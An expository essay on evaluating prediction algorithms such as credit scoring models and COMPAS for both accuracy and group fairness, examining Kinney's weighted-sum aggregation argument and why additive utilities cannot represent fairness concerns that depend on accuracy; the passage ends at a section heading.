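# When fairness matters only at some levels of accuracy: interaction effects in the evaluation of predictive algorithms

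## What does it mean to judge an algorithm on accuracy and fairness together?

A prediction algorithm takes a description of a case and returns a probability for each possible outcome. A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history and gets back a probability that the applicant will repay. Courts use similar tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to estimate who needs treatment. People who evaluate these algorithms usually want the predictions to be accurate, meaning that they come close to what happens, and fair, which most often means that they do not treat one social group worse than another.

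There are many numerical measures of both accuracy and fairness. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, cites a catalogue of eighteen fairness metrics and points out that there are infinitely many acceptable accuracy measures. Anyone who wants a single verdict on an algorithm therefore has to choose some measures and decide how to combine them.

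### Scoring accuracy

A common accuracy measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose an algorithm gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying, with repayment coded as 1 and default as 0. If the applicant repays, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the applicant defaults, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over all the algorithm's forecasts. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better (Vieira, 2026, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*). A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

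We put a minus sign in front of the squared error so that a higher number means "better" on every measure. The forecast above then scores −0.04 or −0.64, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Kinney also uses the minus sign but adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, repayment and default, which doubles every score. The successful forecast then scores −0.08, and a constant forecast of 50% scores −0.5.

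Squaring the error ensures that the true probability gets the best expected score. The expected value of a quantity is its average weighted by probability, found by multiplying each possible value by its chance and adding the results. If the applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 has a worse expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score. Kinney treats strict propriety as the one fairly uncontroversial requirement on a measure of accuracy.

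### Scoring fairness between groups

The main group fairness measures are easiest to see in a table of counts. In this example, a lender's algorithm gives every applicant a repayment probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the lender approves only those with 0.8. To fill in the table, we assume we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, though real lenders rarely know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
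|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, here the share of a group that repays or would repay, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B.

*Equal selection rates* (also "statistical parity" or "demographic parity") require the lender to approve the same share of each group. This lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails the requirement. We can check this without knowing who repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on the measure.

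*Equal error rates* criteria compare how often the lender makes each kind of mistake in each group. With repayment as the "positive" outcome, the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approved: 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 of 68 in group B (about 6%). The false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refused: 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 16 of 32 in group B (50%). "Equalized odds" requires both rates to match across groups, while "equal opportunity", in the version Kinney uses, requires only the false negative rate to match. Some credit studies count default as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the two error rates.

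*Calibration* within groups requires that, in each group, the share of people who repay match the score they were given. Among people with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B repay, which is 80% in each group. Among those with a score of 0.2, 20% in each group would have repaid. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, yet it is two and a half times as likely to reject a creditworthy applicant from group B as one from group A.

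That pattern results from the difference in base rates. Raghavan (2024) explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that when base rates differ, only a perfect algorithm can be calibrated and also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ, and Bargh and colleagues show that only an algorithm that selects at random can then satisfy both.

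Each of these standards can be turned into a fairness measure by making the gap between the groups negative, so that 0 is the best score. For equal opportunity, the lender scores −|0.20 − 0.50| = −0.30. The same standard can be measured in more than one way. Kinney's formula for equal opportunity uses the algorithm's predicted probabilities of default rather than the approve-or-refuse decisions, and averages them over the people in each group who in fact repay. The average is 0.32 in group A and 0.50 in group B, so the score for the same table is −0.18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry notes that it is disputed whether any such statistic captures fairness in the moral sense.

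### From a list of scores to one value

An algorithm's measure vector lists all its accuracy and fairness scores. The imaginary lender's forecasts have a squared error of 0.04 for 160 applicants and 0.64 for the other 40, so their average squared error, or Brier score, is 0.16. With the Brier score for accuracy and the false negative gap for fairness, the algorithm's measure vector is (−0.16, −0.30).

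Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The simplest, a logistic regression that did not use sensitive attributes, had a Brier score of 0.162 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.165 that disadvantaged a marginalized subgroup. Its vector of accuracy and fairness is (−0.162, −0.165), with both numbers negated so that higher is better.

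About 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted. If the applicants in the test defaulted at that rate, giving every applicant a 15.2% chance of default would have scored 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.129, which is better than the model's accuracy figure. But the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, is 0.734, where guessing would give 0.5. So the model sorts applicants usefully even though its stated probabilities are poor, and an evaluator may want both the accuracy figure and the AUC in the vector.

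Kinney's own example is a vector of three measurements of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The vector is (−0.459, −0.740, −0.145), and its entries are, in order, the Brier score in its doubled form, the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability that the algorithm gave to what happened), and equal opportunity. An algorithm that always answered 50% would get −0.5 and −0.693 on the two accuracy measures, so COMPAS does better than it on the Brier score and worse on the logarithmic score. The accuracy figures depend heavily on how COMPAS's scores out of ten are converted to probabilities. Kinney reads a 7 as a 70% chance of reoffending, while Raghavan suggests using the share of people with each score who did reoffend.

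Scores alone do not show how much anyone cares about them. A single-measure utility is a function that says how good each value of one measure is, regardless of the other measures. Kinney requires only that it rise with the measure, so its shape can vary. The curve flattens out for someone who sees little point in improvements above a certain level, and is a straight line for someone who values every equal step the same. The shape matters a good deal. Kinney tries one function that divides one by the size of the fairness gap, which gives COMPAS's fairness score of −0.145 a utility of 6.90, and another that takes the logarithm of that result, which gives 1.93.

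The overall value of an algorithm is a single number for how good its scores on all the measures are, taken together, for someone who cares about both accuracy and fairness. Kinney argues that it should be a weighted sum of the utilities of the individual scores.

The argument uses lotteries, which are probability distributions over measure vectors. Someone choosing an algorithm usually faces a lottery, because they do not yet know how the algorithm will score on next year's applicants. For example, a model might have an even chance of scoring (−0.16, −0.30) or (−0.20, −0.10). If a lender assigns an overall value of 6 to the first vector and 10 to the second, the lottery has an expected overall value of 8, and the lender should prefer it to any lottery with a lower expected overall value.

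### A gap that matters only at some levels of accuracy

Suppose a lender cares about the gap in false negative rates, but only if the model is accurate enough to be used. The lender is choosing among four models and will not deploy any with an accuracy below −0.20.

| Model | Accuracy (Brier, negated) | Fairness (false negative gap, negated) |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Q | −0.16 | −0.30 |
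| R | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| S | −0.24 | −0.30 |

The lender prefers P to Q, perhaps strongly, because under Q many more creditworthy people in one group will go without a loan. The lender is indifferent between R and S because neither will ever be used to decide an application, so nobody will be affected by the larger gap.

An example from Bargh and colleagues shows that a small gap between groups can mean little when the model is useless. Their hypothetical bank has 8,000 mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers, of whom 33% would repay, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 10% would. In their first set of numbers, the algorithm preselects 30% of each group, including 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Because selection is unrelated to repayment, the two groups have equal selection rates and equal error rates of both kinds, so the algorithm satisfies these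 fairness measures perfectly. But the lender has no use for it, because it is right about 4,720 applicants, whereas rejecting everyone would be right about 5,800.

A regulator might instead care about the gap only when errors are frequent, on the ground that very few people bear it when nearly every decision is right. The gap can still be large when the overall error rate is low. If only 10 of 1,000 applicants in a group are creditworthy and the lender refuses all 1,000, then 99% of the decisions are correct but the false negative rate is 100%. If the lender refuses no creditworthy applicants in the other group, the fairness score is −1, the worst possible. This regulator would disregard that score because it concerns ten people, but would give full weight to a much smaller gap where a fifth of all decisions are wrong. If the regulator's threshold for "frequent" fell between the two accuracy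 levels in the table, the regulator would be indifferent between P and Q but prefer R to S, the opposite pattern to the lender's.

The lender and the regulator both have a conditional fairness concern, meaning that fairness matters to them at some levels of accuracy and not at all at others. This is an extreme form of interaction, in which the value of a gain on one measure depends on the level of another. Kinney grants that people may often care about such interactions, but leaves them out of the main argument to simplify the exposition. The question is whether the sum of a utility for accuracy and a utility for fairness can represent the lender's or the regulator's preferences and, if it can't, what should replace it.

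### What can be built and what is valued

In a different sense, "interaction" can refer to a link between accuracy and fairness in the algorithms that engineers can build. Alcarva found that moving from logistic regression to a neural network raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792, but the marginalized subgroup's selection rate fell from 0.67 to 0.58 of the comparison group's. Higher accuracy did not always come with lower fairness, since a model trained with a correction for group differences beat the logistic regression on both measures, with an AUC of 0.765 and a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, describes another link, that the conflict between different fairness measures tends to shrink as an algorithm's errors do. These are findings about data and methods, and a better data set or a new training technique can overturn them.

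Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, separate what algorithms can achieve from what an evaluator values. Their feasible set contains every pair of group error rates that some algorithm can reach with the available inputs. The designer then chooses from this set according to their preferences. One designer minimizes total error. Another looks first at the gap between the groups' error rates and uses total error only to break ties. A third, when comparing two algorithms, considers the gap only if neither is at least as accurate for both groups and more accurate for one. All three may choose different algorithms from the same feasible set.

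Either kind of interaction can occur without the other. An evaluator might be willing, at every level of accuracy, to accept a Brier score 0.01 worse in order to narrow the gap by 0.10. These values contain no interaction, even if engineers find that each further narrowing of the gap reduces accuracy more than the last. The lender, by contrast, would be indifferent between R and S even if engineers could produce any combination of scores. Kinney's weighted sum is a thesis about values because it concerns how a person ranks measure vectors, including those that no engineer could produce.

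## Why add up separate utilities for accuracy and fairness?

Someone with separate utilities for accuracy and fairness could, for example, add them, multiply them, or judge each algorithm by the lower of the two. Kinney argues for a weighted sum from two premises. The first is that the evaluator ranks lotteries by their expected overall value. The second is that if two lotteries have the same expected utility on every measure, the evaluator must count them as equally good overall. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that, under these premises, overall value is a weighted sum of the separate utilities.

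### The steps of the argument

A utility for accuracy takes a single number, such as −0.16, while the overall value takes a whole measure vector, such as (−0.16, −0.30). Kinney therefore extends each single-measure utility to the whole vector, so that it still depends only on the entry for its own measure. The extended accuracy utility is the same for (−0.16, −0.30) as for (−0.16, −0.05), because both have the same accuracy score. It describes an evaluator who cares only about accuracy and ranks lotteries by their expected accuracy utility. Every other measure has a similar ranking, for an evaluator who cares only about that measure.

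Condition D, a form of Pareto indifference, connects these rankings to the overall one. If two lotteries have the same expected utility on every measure the evaluator cares about, they must have the same expected overall value. For example, suppose model X is certain to have a utility of 5 for both accuracy and fairness. Model Y has a 50% chance of 8 for accuracy and 2 for fairness, and a 50% chance of 2 for accuracy and 8 for fairness. Both models have an expected utility of 5 on each measure, so under D the evaluator must be indifferent between them.

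Kinney's Proposition 1 states that any overall value that satisfies D has this form:

overall value = α + (w₁ × utility on measure 1) + (w₂ × utility on measure 2) + …

The constant α is the same for every algorithm, so it never affects a comparison between them. Each weight w sets how much a measure counts relative to the others.

The sum is linear in the utilities, not in the raw scores, although the paper's abstract describes it as a linear combination of accuracy and fairness metrics. Suppose the fairness utility is the natural logarithm of one divided by the gap between groups. Narrowing the gap from 0.30 to 0.20 adds 0.41 to the utility, while narrowing it from 0.20 to 0.10 adds 0.69. Equal reductions in the gap can therefore add different amounts to the sum, but the amount each reduction adds is the same at every level of accuracy.

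### Harsanyi's theorem and why it works

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) contains a theorem about people's utilities. Suppose each person in a society ranks lotteries by expected utility, and society's ranking also follows the expected value of some function. Suppose too that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then society's function must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Kinney's proposition is the same theorem with a measure in place of each person.

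Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with gambles over fruit for two people, Ann and Bob. Their proof carries over to accuracy and fairness. Take an evaluator whose accuracy utility is 0 at a score of −0.25 and 1 at −0.15, and whose fairness utility is 0 at a score of −0.30 and 1 at −0.10. A coin toss settles each of these two lotteries, which are written as (accuracy, fairness):

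| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good scores together | (−0.15, −0.10) | (−0.25, −0.30) |
| Good scores apart | (−0.15, −0.30) | (−0.25, −0.10) |

In both lotteries, accuracy has an even chance of being −0.15 or −0.25, and fairness has an even chance of being −0.10 or −0.30. The expected utility on each measure is 0.5 in both lotteries, so D requires them to have the same expected overall value. Every vector has the same probability, so the overall values in the top row must add up to the same total as those in the bottom row. Suppose the evaluator assigns 0 to the vector with two bad scores, 4 to the one where only accuracy is good, and 3 to the one where only fairness is good. The vector with two good scores must then be worth 7.

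Scores in between can be valued in a similar way. Suppose the accuracy utility is 0.7 at a score of −0.19. Someone who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between a certain −0.19 and a gamble with a 70% chance of −0.15 and a 30% chance of −0.25. If fairness stays at −0.30 throughout, the certain score and the gamble are equally good on both measures, so by D they are equally good overall. The gamble is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, so (−0.19, −0.30) is also worth 2.8. The same reasoning applies to every accuracy score and every fairness score, and the overall value of any vector is a weighted sum, 4 times its accuracy utility plus 3 times its fairness utility.

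This proof assumes that any score on one measure can occur with any score on another, which is not always possible. An algorithm with a perfect Brier score gave a probability of 1 to everything that happened, so its logarithmic score must be perfect as well. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on this assumption in his own proof without stating it. Later authors proved the theorem without it, but their mathematics is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique. Kinney follows one of these later proofs, by Kim Border. In that proof, if the overall value were not a constant plus a weighted sum, two lotteries would tie on every measure but differ in overall value, which D rules out.

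De Meyer and Mongin (1995) prove in *A note on affine aggregation* that, for anyone who ranks lotteries by expected value, Pareto indifference holds if and only if the overall value is a constant plus a weighted sum. So an evaluator who ranks lotteries this way but doesn't want to use a weighted sum has to reject D.

D does not guarantee that the weights are positive. An evaluator who gave fairness a weight of −3, and so preferred unfair algorithms, would still be indifferent whenever two lotteries tied on every measure. De Meyer and Mongin show that the weights must all be positive if the evaluator also accepts that a lottery is better overall when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

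### Is condition D reasonable?

Kinney supports D by imagining a separate agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, then a group that treats all its members' interests as equally important should be indifferent too. Kinney calls this "ex ante egalitarianism", where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out, which is also when the evaluator must choose.

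Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that final outcomes matter more than prospects beforehand. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she can make only one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with excellent vision, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, with an even chance of either child getting the better result. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it is the better prospect for both. But Teresa cares about whoever ends up worse off, and would rather have both children at 0.8 than one at 1 and the other at 0.65. She would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would do better under the second, whichever child that was, so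 Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it even without knowing.

The example is meant to counter a rule about prospects that are better for everyone, but it also counts against Pareto indifference. If the lucky child's utility were 0.95, each child would have an expected utility of 0.8 under either medicine. Pareto indifference would then require Teresa to be indifferent, although she would have at least as much reason as before to choose the first.

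Models X and Y are the equivalent case for algorithms. Each of the two imagined agents considers them equally good, but only Y can turn out to be very inaccurate or very unfair. Kinney concedes that the objection is powerful when the utilities belong to real people, because one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. But the agents who each care about only one measure are hypothetical, and if they existed, we would think them "viciously myopic". On this view, nobody is wronged when one imagined agent does badly so that another can do well.

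This reply takes away one reason for preferring X, but an evaluator may have others. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rely on the principle that someone who would rank two options the same way however the uncertainty turned out should rank them that way now. Imagine a hospital that has little use for an algorithm that is either very inaccurate or very unfair. It prefers utilities of 5 and 5 to either 8 and 2 or 2 and 8. It would therefore choose X whichever way Y turned out, so by this principle it should choose X now, even though no imagined agent has a complaint. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument does not cover choices in which only one person's interests are at stake, because the best option then depends on how the gamble turns out, but X is better for the hospital in both cases.

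The reply also weakens the original case for D. A group may owe its members equal consideration, but it is less clear why an evaluator who cares about both accuracy and fairness should have to be indifferent between two options whenever an agent who cares only about accuracy and an agent who cares only about fairness are both indifferent.

Schwarz (2022), in *Harsanyi's trick*, applies the theorem to the features of a holiday, which is closer to Kinney's use of it than Harsanyi's own. In the example, a holiday's value depends on how far away it is and how long it lasts. Schwarz defines the distance of a lottery between two holidays as the average of their distances, weighted by their chances, and does the same for duration. Together with the expected value rule, these definitions imply that the value of a holiday is its distance plus its duration, if both are measured on a scale from 0 to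 1 and count equally. Schwarz objects that the assumptions, though each is plausible alone, jointly exclude interactions, such as a long stay being worth more when the destination is far away.

In Kinney's version, the assumption that does this is explicit. Under D, only the expected utility on each measure matters, so it makes no difference which scores occur together. An evaluator who prefers one row of the coin-toss table to the other therefore disagrees with D.

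One can also justify adding separate utilities without imagining any agents. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* (Bossert and Peters 1998) studies a single decision maker whose options have several attributes. If the attributes are accuracy and fairness, two conditions are enough for a sum. First, the evaluator must rank gambles on accuracy the same way at every level of fairness. Second, for each level of fairness, there must be two accuracy levels of different value such that, in a 50-50 gamble between that fairness level and the worst one, the evaluator does not mind which fairness level comes with the better accuracy. Evaluators can check both conditions against their own preferences by comparing particular pairs of gambles.

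### Can a weaker condition avoid the sum?

Kinney mentions a different condition, weak Pareto, which requires a lottery with a higher expected utility on every measure to be better overall but requires nothing about ties. The economist John Weymark showed that an overall value can satisfy weak Pareto without being a weighted sum. Kinney responds that D is also well supported, and concludes that the overall value is still a weighted sum.

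Weymark's result gives critics of D a way out only in unusual cases. De Meyer and Mongin, who report the same results as Weymark on this point, give an example with two utilities that are exact opposites, so that any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. No option is better on both, so weak Pareto never applies and places no limits on the overall value.

If at least one option is better than another on every measure, weak Pareto leads to a weighted sum, as De Meyer and Mongin prove. Accuracy and fairness meet this condition, since (−0.15, −0.10) is better than (−0.25, −0.30) on both. To see why the condition matters, suppose lotteries K and L tie on every measure, but the evaluator gives K a higher overall value. If we mix a small chance of (−0.15, −0.10) into L and an equal chance of (−0.25, −0.30) into K, L becomes better on every measure, so weak Pareto requires L to be better overall.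 But if that chance is small enough, K still has the higher overall value. The evaluator therefore cannot satisfy weak Pareto while violating D.

So a critic of the sum who ranks lotteries by expected value has to reject weak Pareto as well as D, which is a larger concession than Kinney's discussion suggests. The critic can still hold that when the scores are known, an algorithm with higher scores on every measure is better. Multiplying a positive accuracy utility by a positive fairness utility, instead of adding them, satisfies that rule.

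Another option is to keep D and give up the expected value rule for the overall ranking. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that some critics of Harsanyi have questioned whether the axioms of expected utility should apply to a ranking of what is better overall, whatever their merits as rules of rationality. For example, an evaluator could rank each lottery by the lower of its expected accuracy utility and its expected fairness utility. Lotteries that tie on both measures would then tie overall, as D requires, but the ranking would not come from a weighted sum. This option has a drawback too, since the evaluator would have to give up a standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

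### The COMPAS example

Kinney applies the sum to 7,212 defendant records from Broward County, Florida, which Julia Angwin and colleagues compiled to audit COMPAS. The equal-opportunity score of −0.145 is calculated from the defendants who did not reoffend. On average, COMPAS's scores imply a risk of nearly 44% for the Black defendants in this group and 29% for the others.

In the first version of the calculation, the utility on each of the three measures is one divided by the size of the score. The second version replaces the fairness utility with its logarithm.

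| Measure | Score | Utility, first version | Utility, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |
| Overall value with equal weights | | 3.48 | 1.82 |

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the overall value is a weighted average of the three utilities. It is highest when all the weight is on the measure with the highest utility. In the first version, that measure is equal opportunity, so COMPAS looks best to someone who cares only about fairness.

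Kinney finds this strange, because the audit is known for showing that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants. One response is to accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. The other is to make the fairness utility penalize unfairness more strongly, which is the purpose of the logarithm. COMPAS then looks best to someone who cares only about the Brier score. An evaluator who splits the weight equally between the Brier score and equal opportunity gets an overall value of 2.05, still higher than the 1.35 for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score.

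The numbers don't support the first response, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Dividing the fairness utility by ten and multiplying its weight by ten would leave every comparison between algorithms unchanged, but COMPAS's fairness utility would drop from 6.90 to 0.69, the lowest of the three. So 6.90 being larger than 2.18 does not show that COMPAS is more fair than accurate. Kinney also warns that a single algorithm's overall value means very little by itself, and is mainly useful for comparing algorithms when the evaluator's weights and utilities stay fixed.

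### What is left to debate

The weights express how important each measure is. They may also have to correct for scale, since a measure whose utility runs into the thousands would otherwise outweigh one that stays between 0 and 1. Kinney leaves open both the weights and the shapes of the utility functions, and thinks people should settle them through moral and political deliberation, with only the addition itself beyond debate.

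Kinney uses utility functions to show how strongly someone cares about an improvement, but because the argument relies on expected utility, their shape also determines which risks the evaluator should take. Suppose a lender can have a gap of 0.10 for certain, or an even chance of a gap of 0.05 or 0.45. If utility is one divided by the gap, the gamble has an expected utility of 11.1 and the certain gap has a utility of 10, so the lender should gamble. With the logarithm, the values are 1.90 for the gamble and 2.30 for the certain gap, so the lender should not. Someone might feel that the last steps toward equality are the most valuable and still not want to gamble on reaching them. Greaves discusses a similar objection to Harsanyi by Amartya Sen and Weymark, that a utility function based on choices between lotteries may not measure how well off a person is.

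An evaluator has a lot of freedom in choosing weights and the shapes of the utilities, but the same choices apply at every level of accuracy. Compare COMPAS with an imaginary algorithm that gives almost every defendant a 50% risk and has a fairness gap of 0.001. The imaginary algorithm's doubled Brier score is about −0.5, which has a utility of 2.00, and its logarithmic fairness utility is 6.91. Suppose an evaluator uses only these two measures and thinks the imaginary algorithm is too uninformative to be worth having, however small its gap. For COMPAS to score higher, the weight on fairness has to be below about 3.5%. The same low weight applies when the evaluator compares two highly accurate algorithms, where fairness may be a major concern. The evaluator could instead choose a fairness utility that levels off when the gap is small, but then small gaps would also matter less when comparing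 accurate algorithms.

Each utility depends on only one measure, so their sum cannot represent interactions such as the lender's or the regulator's. Kinney acknowledges this restriction but attributes it to "ease of exposition", since the proposition also holds for utility functions that depend on several measures at once.

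## Why can a sum not express a fairness concern that depends on accuracy?

The lender's four models form a two-by-two table, with accuracy either high or low and fairness either high or low. Suppose the overall value an evaluator assigns to each model is a weighted sum. Let A and a be the weighted contributions of high and low accuracy, and let F and f be those of high and low fairness.

| | High fairness (−0.05) | Low fairness (−0.30) | Gain from higher fairness |
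|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy (−0.16) | P: A + F | Q: A + f | F − f |
| Low accuracy (−0.24) | R: a + F | S: a + f | F − f |

The gain is F − f in both rows, because A cancels when we subtract Q from P, and a cancels when we subtract S from R. The lender prefers P to Q, which requires F − f to be positive, but is indifferent between R and S, which requires it to be zero. No numbers satisfy both requirements. The regulator is indifferent between P and Q but prefers R to S, which leads to the same contradiction.

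This proof holds for any weights and any shapes of the utilities. A larger weight on fairness raises the gain in both rows, and a weight of zero removes it from both. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give a graphical version. In a plot of overall value against accuracy, with one curve for each level of fairness, the overall value is a sum if and only if all the curves are vertical shifts of one another. The lender's curves for gaps of 0.05 and 0.30 coincide below an accuracy of −0.20 and separate above it, so no vertical shift turns one into the other.

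A lender might try to solve the problem with an accuracy utility that drops steeply below −0.20. Every unusable model would then rank below every usable one, but R would still wrongly rank above S. This mistake is harmless if the scores are known and at least one model is usable, because the lender would choose neither R nor S. It matters when the scores are uncertain, as the lotteries below show.

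For the regulator, the mistake can matter even when the scores are known. Suppose a fifth model, T, has an accuracy of −0.159 and a gap of 0.30. The regulator ignores the gap at this level of accuracy, so it prefers T to the slightly less accurate P. With a sum, T beats P only if narrowing the gap from 0.30 to 0.05 is worth less than an accuracy gain of 0.001. The same narrowing would then be worth just as little where errors are frequent, which is where the regulator cares about the gap.

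The lender could also change the fairness measure. Kinney defines a fairness measure broadly, as any rule that turns an algorithm, its predictions, the true outcomes and some further instructions into a number. The lender could therefore use a measure that equals the negated gap when accuracy is at least −0.20 and equals 0 otherwise. R and S would both score 0, and a sum could treat them as equally good. The lender's condition would remain, but in the measure instead of the overall value. And S would have a perfect fairness score despite a gap of 0.30, so the score would no longer measure how fair the algorithm is.

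### Changing the scale

When the scores are known, only the order of the overall values matters. We can replace the values with any other numbers in the same order, for example by taking the square root of each, without changing any choice. So perhaps the lender's values could be written as a sum if we rescaled them in the right way.

Suppose the lender values P at 10, Q at 6, and R and S at 1 each. An increasing rescaling can change the difference between P and Q, but it cannot reduce it to zero. It also keeps R and S equal, because it turns equal numbers into equal numbers. After any such rescaling, fairness still adds something in the top row and nothing in the bottom row, so the result is not a sum.

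Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a similar problem in psychology experiments, where a researcher measures how often people recall something correctly but wants to draw conclusions about the memory behind the answers. If the researcher knows only that better memory produces more correct answers, they can conclude nothing definite about memory from most interactions in the data, because a different scale could remove or even reverse them. The exceptions are interactions in which the plotted curves cross or touch. The lender's two curves touch at an accuracy of −0.24, so no change of scale removes this interaction.

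Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the other kind of interaction with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers per hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 kilometers per hour, but they save different amounts of time, so whether there is an interaction depends on whether we measure speed or time.

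Wagenmakers and colleagues also add a category for interactions on the cusp between removable and nonremovable, and the lender's preferences are close to that boundary. If the lender valued R at 1.01 instead of 1, the order would be P, Q, R, S without ties. A sum can produce that order. For example, if high accuracy adds 5 and high fairness adds 1, the four models score 6, 5, 1 and 0. A sum can therefore reproduce the ranking of these four models when the fairness concern almost disappears at low accuracy, but not when it disappears completely.

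### When fairness always counts, but not equally

Many people who care about an interaction may hold a milder view than the lender's, in which fairness always has value but has more when accuracy is high. Multiplying the accuracy and fairness utilities represents this view. Suppose an auditor's accuracy utility is 4 for high accuracy and 2 for low, and the fairness utility is 4 for high fairness and 1 for low. Moving from low to high fairness then adds 12 to the product when accuracy is high and 6 when it is low.

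| Model | Accuracy utility × fairness utility | Base-2 logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 |
| Q | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 |
| R | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 |
| S | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |

Higher fairness adds 12 to the product at high accuracy but only 6 at low accuracy. It adds 2 to the logarithm in both cases, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Both columns rank the models P, R, Q, S, so an auditor who always knows the scores will make the same choices with either. Those choices therefore do not show whether fairness is really worth more at high accuracy.

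The method works only for positive utilities. If the accuracy utility were zero below the lender's floor, the product would be zero for both R and S, and zero has no logarithm. The auditor would then have the lender's preferences, which no rescaling can turn into a sum. The method also fails on the raw scores, because both are negative. Multiplying them gives 0.008 for P and 0.048 for Q, so the less fair model would rank higher.

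Some graded interactions cannot be removed even when every utility is positive. The overall values below are those of an evaluator who always prefers more accuracy and more fairness, and who values each step up in fairness more as accuracy rises.

| | Low fairness | Middle fairness | High fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Middle accuracy | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Low accuracy | 2 | 4 | 6 |

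This evaluator values high accuracy with middle fairness and middle accuracy with high fairness equally, at 12. A sum can match this tie only if the step from middle to high is worth the same on both measures. The evaluator also values middle accuracy with low fairness and low accuracy with middle fairness equally, at 4, so the step from low to middle would have to be worth the same on both measures too. The full step from low to high would then be worth the same on both, and high accuracy with low fairness would tie with low accuracy and high fairness. But this evaluator values them at 8 and 6. Rescaling the values cannot turn that preference into a tie, so no sum gives this ranking.

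This evaluator violates the Thomsen condition, which requires the third tie whenever the other two hold. Abdellaoui and Gonzales list it among the conditions for ranking known outcomes by a sum, along with independence, often called preferential independence. Independence requires that if one fairness score is at least as good as another at some level of accuracy, it is at least as good at every level, and likewise for accuracy scores. The lender violates independence, because a gap of 0.30 is as good as a gap of 0.05 at low accuracy but not at high accuracy. The evaluator in the last table satisfies independence and violates only the Thomsen condition.

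If the ranking is complete and consistent, and both measures matter, the two conditions together guarantee that the ranking can be expressed as a sum, given some technical assumptions. One of these is that the scores vary finely enough for many ties to exist. A lender comparing a few models may find no ties, and then can't test the Thomsen condition.

With three or more measures, independence must hold for groups of measures as well as single ones. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, give an example from their own housing preferences. Other things being equal, they always preferred a farm over a city apartment and a 20-minute drive to work over an hour's drive. With a fast train nearby, they preferred the farm with the long drive over the apartment with the short one. Without the train, they preferred the apartment. No sum can represent these preferences,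 although each feature taken separately was always worth having.

The same could happen with an evaluator who wants small gaps in both false positives and false negatives, but whose willingness to trade one gap for the other depends on accuracy. Gonzales notes in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* that with three or more measures, independence implies the Thomsen condition if each measure can vary finely enough to make up for changes in the others. He also shows that this implication can fail if only two of three measures vary this way.

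### Two lotteries with the same chances on each measure

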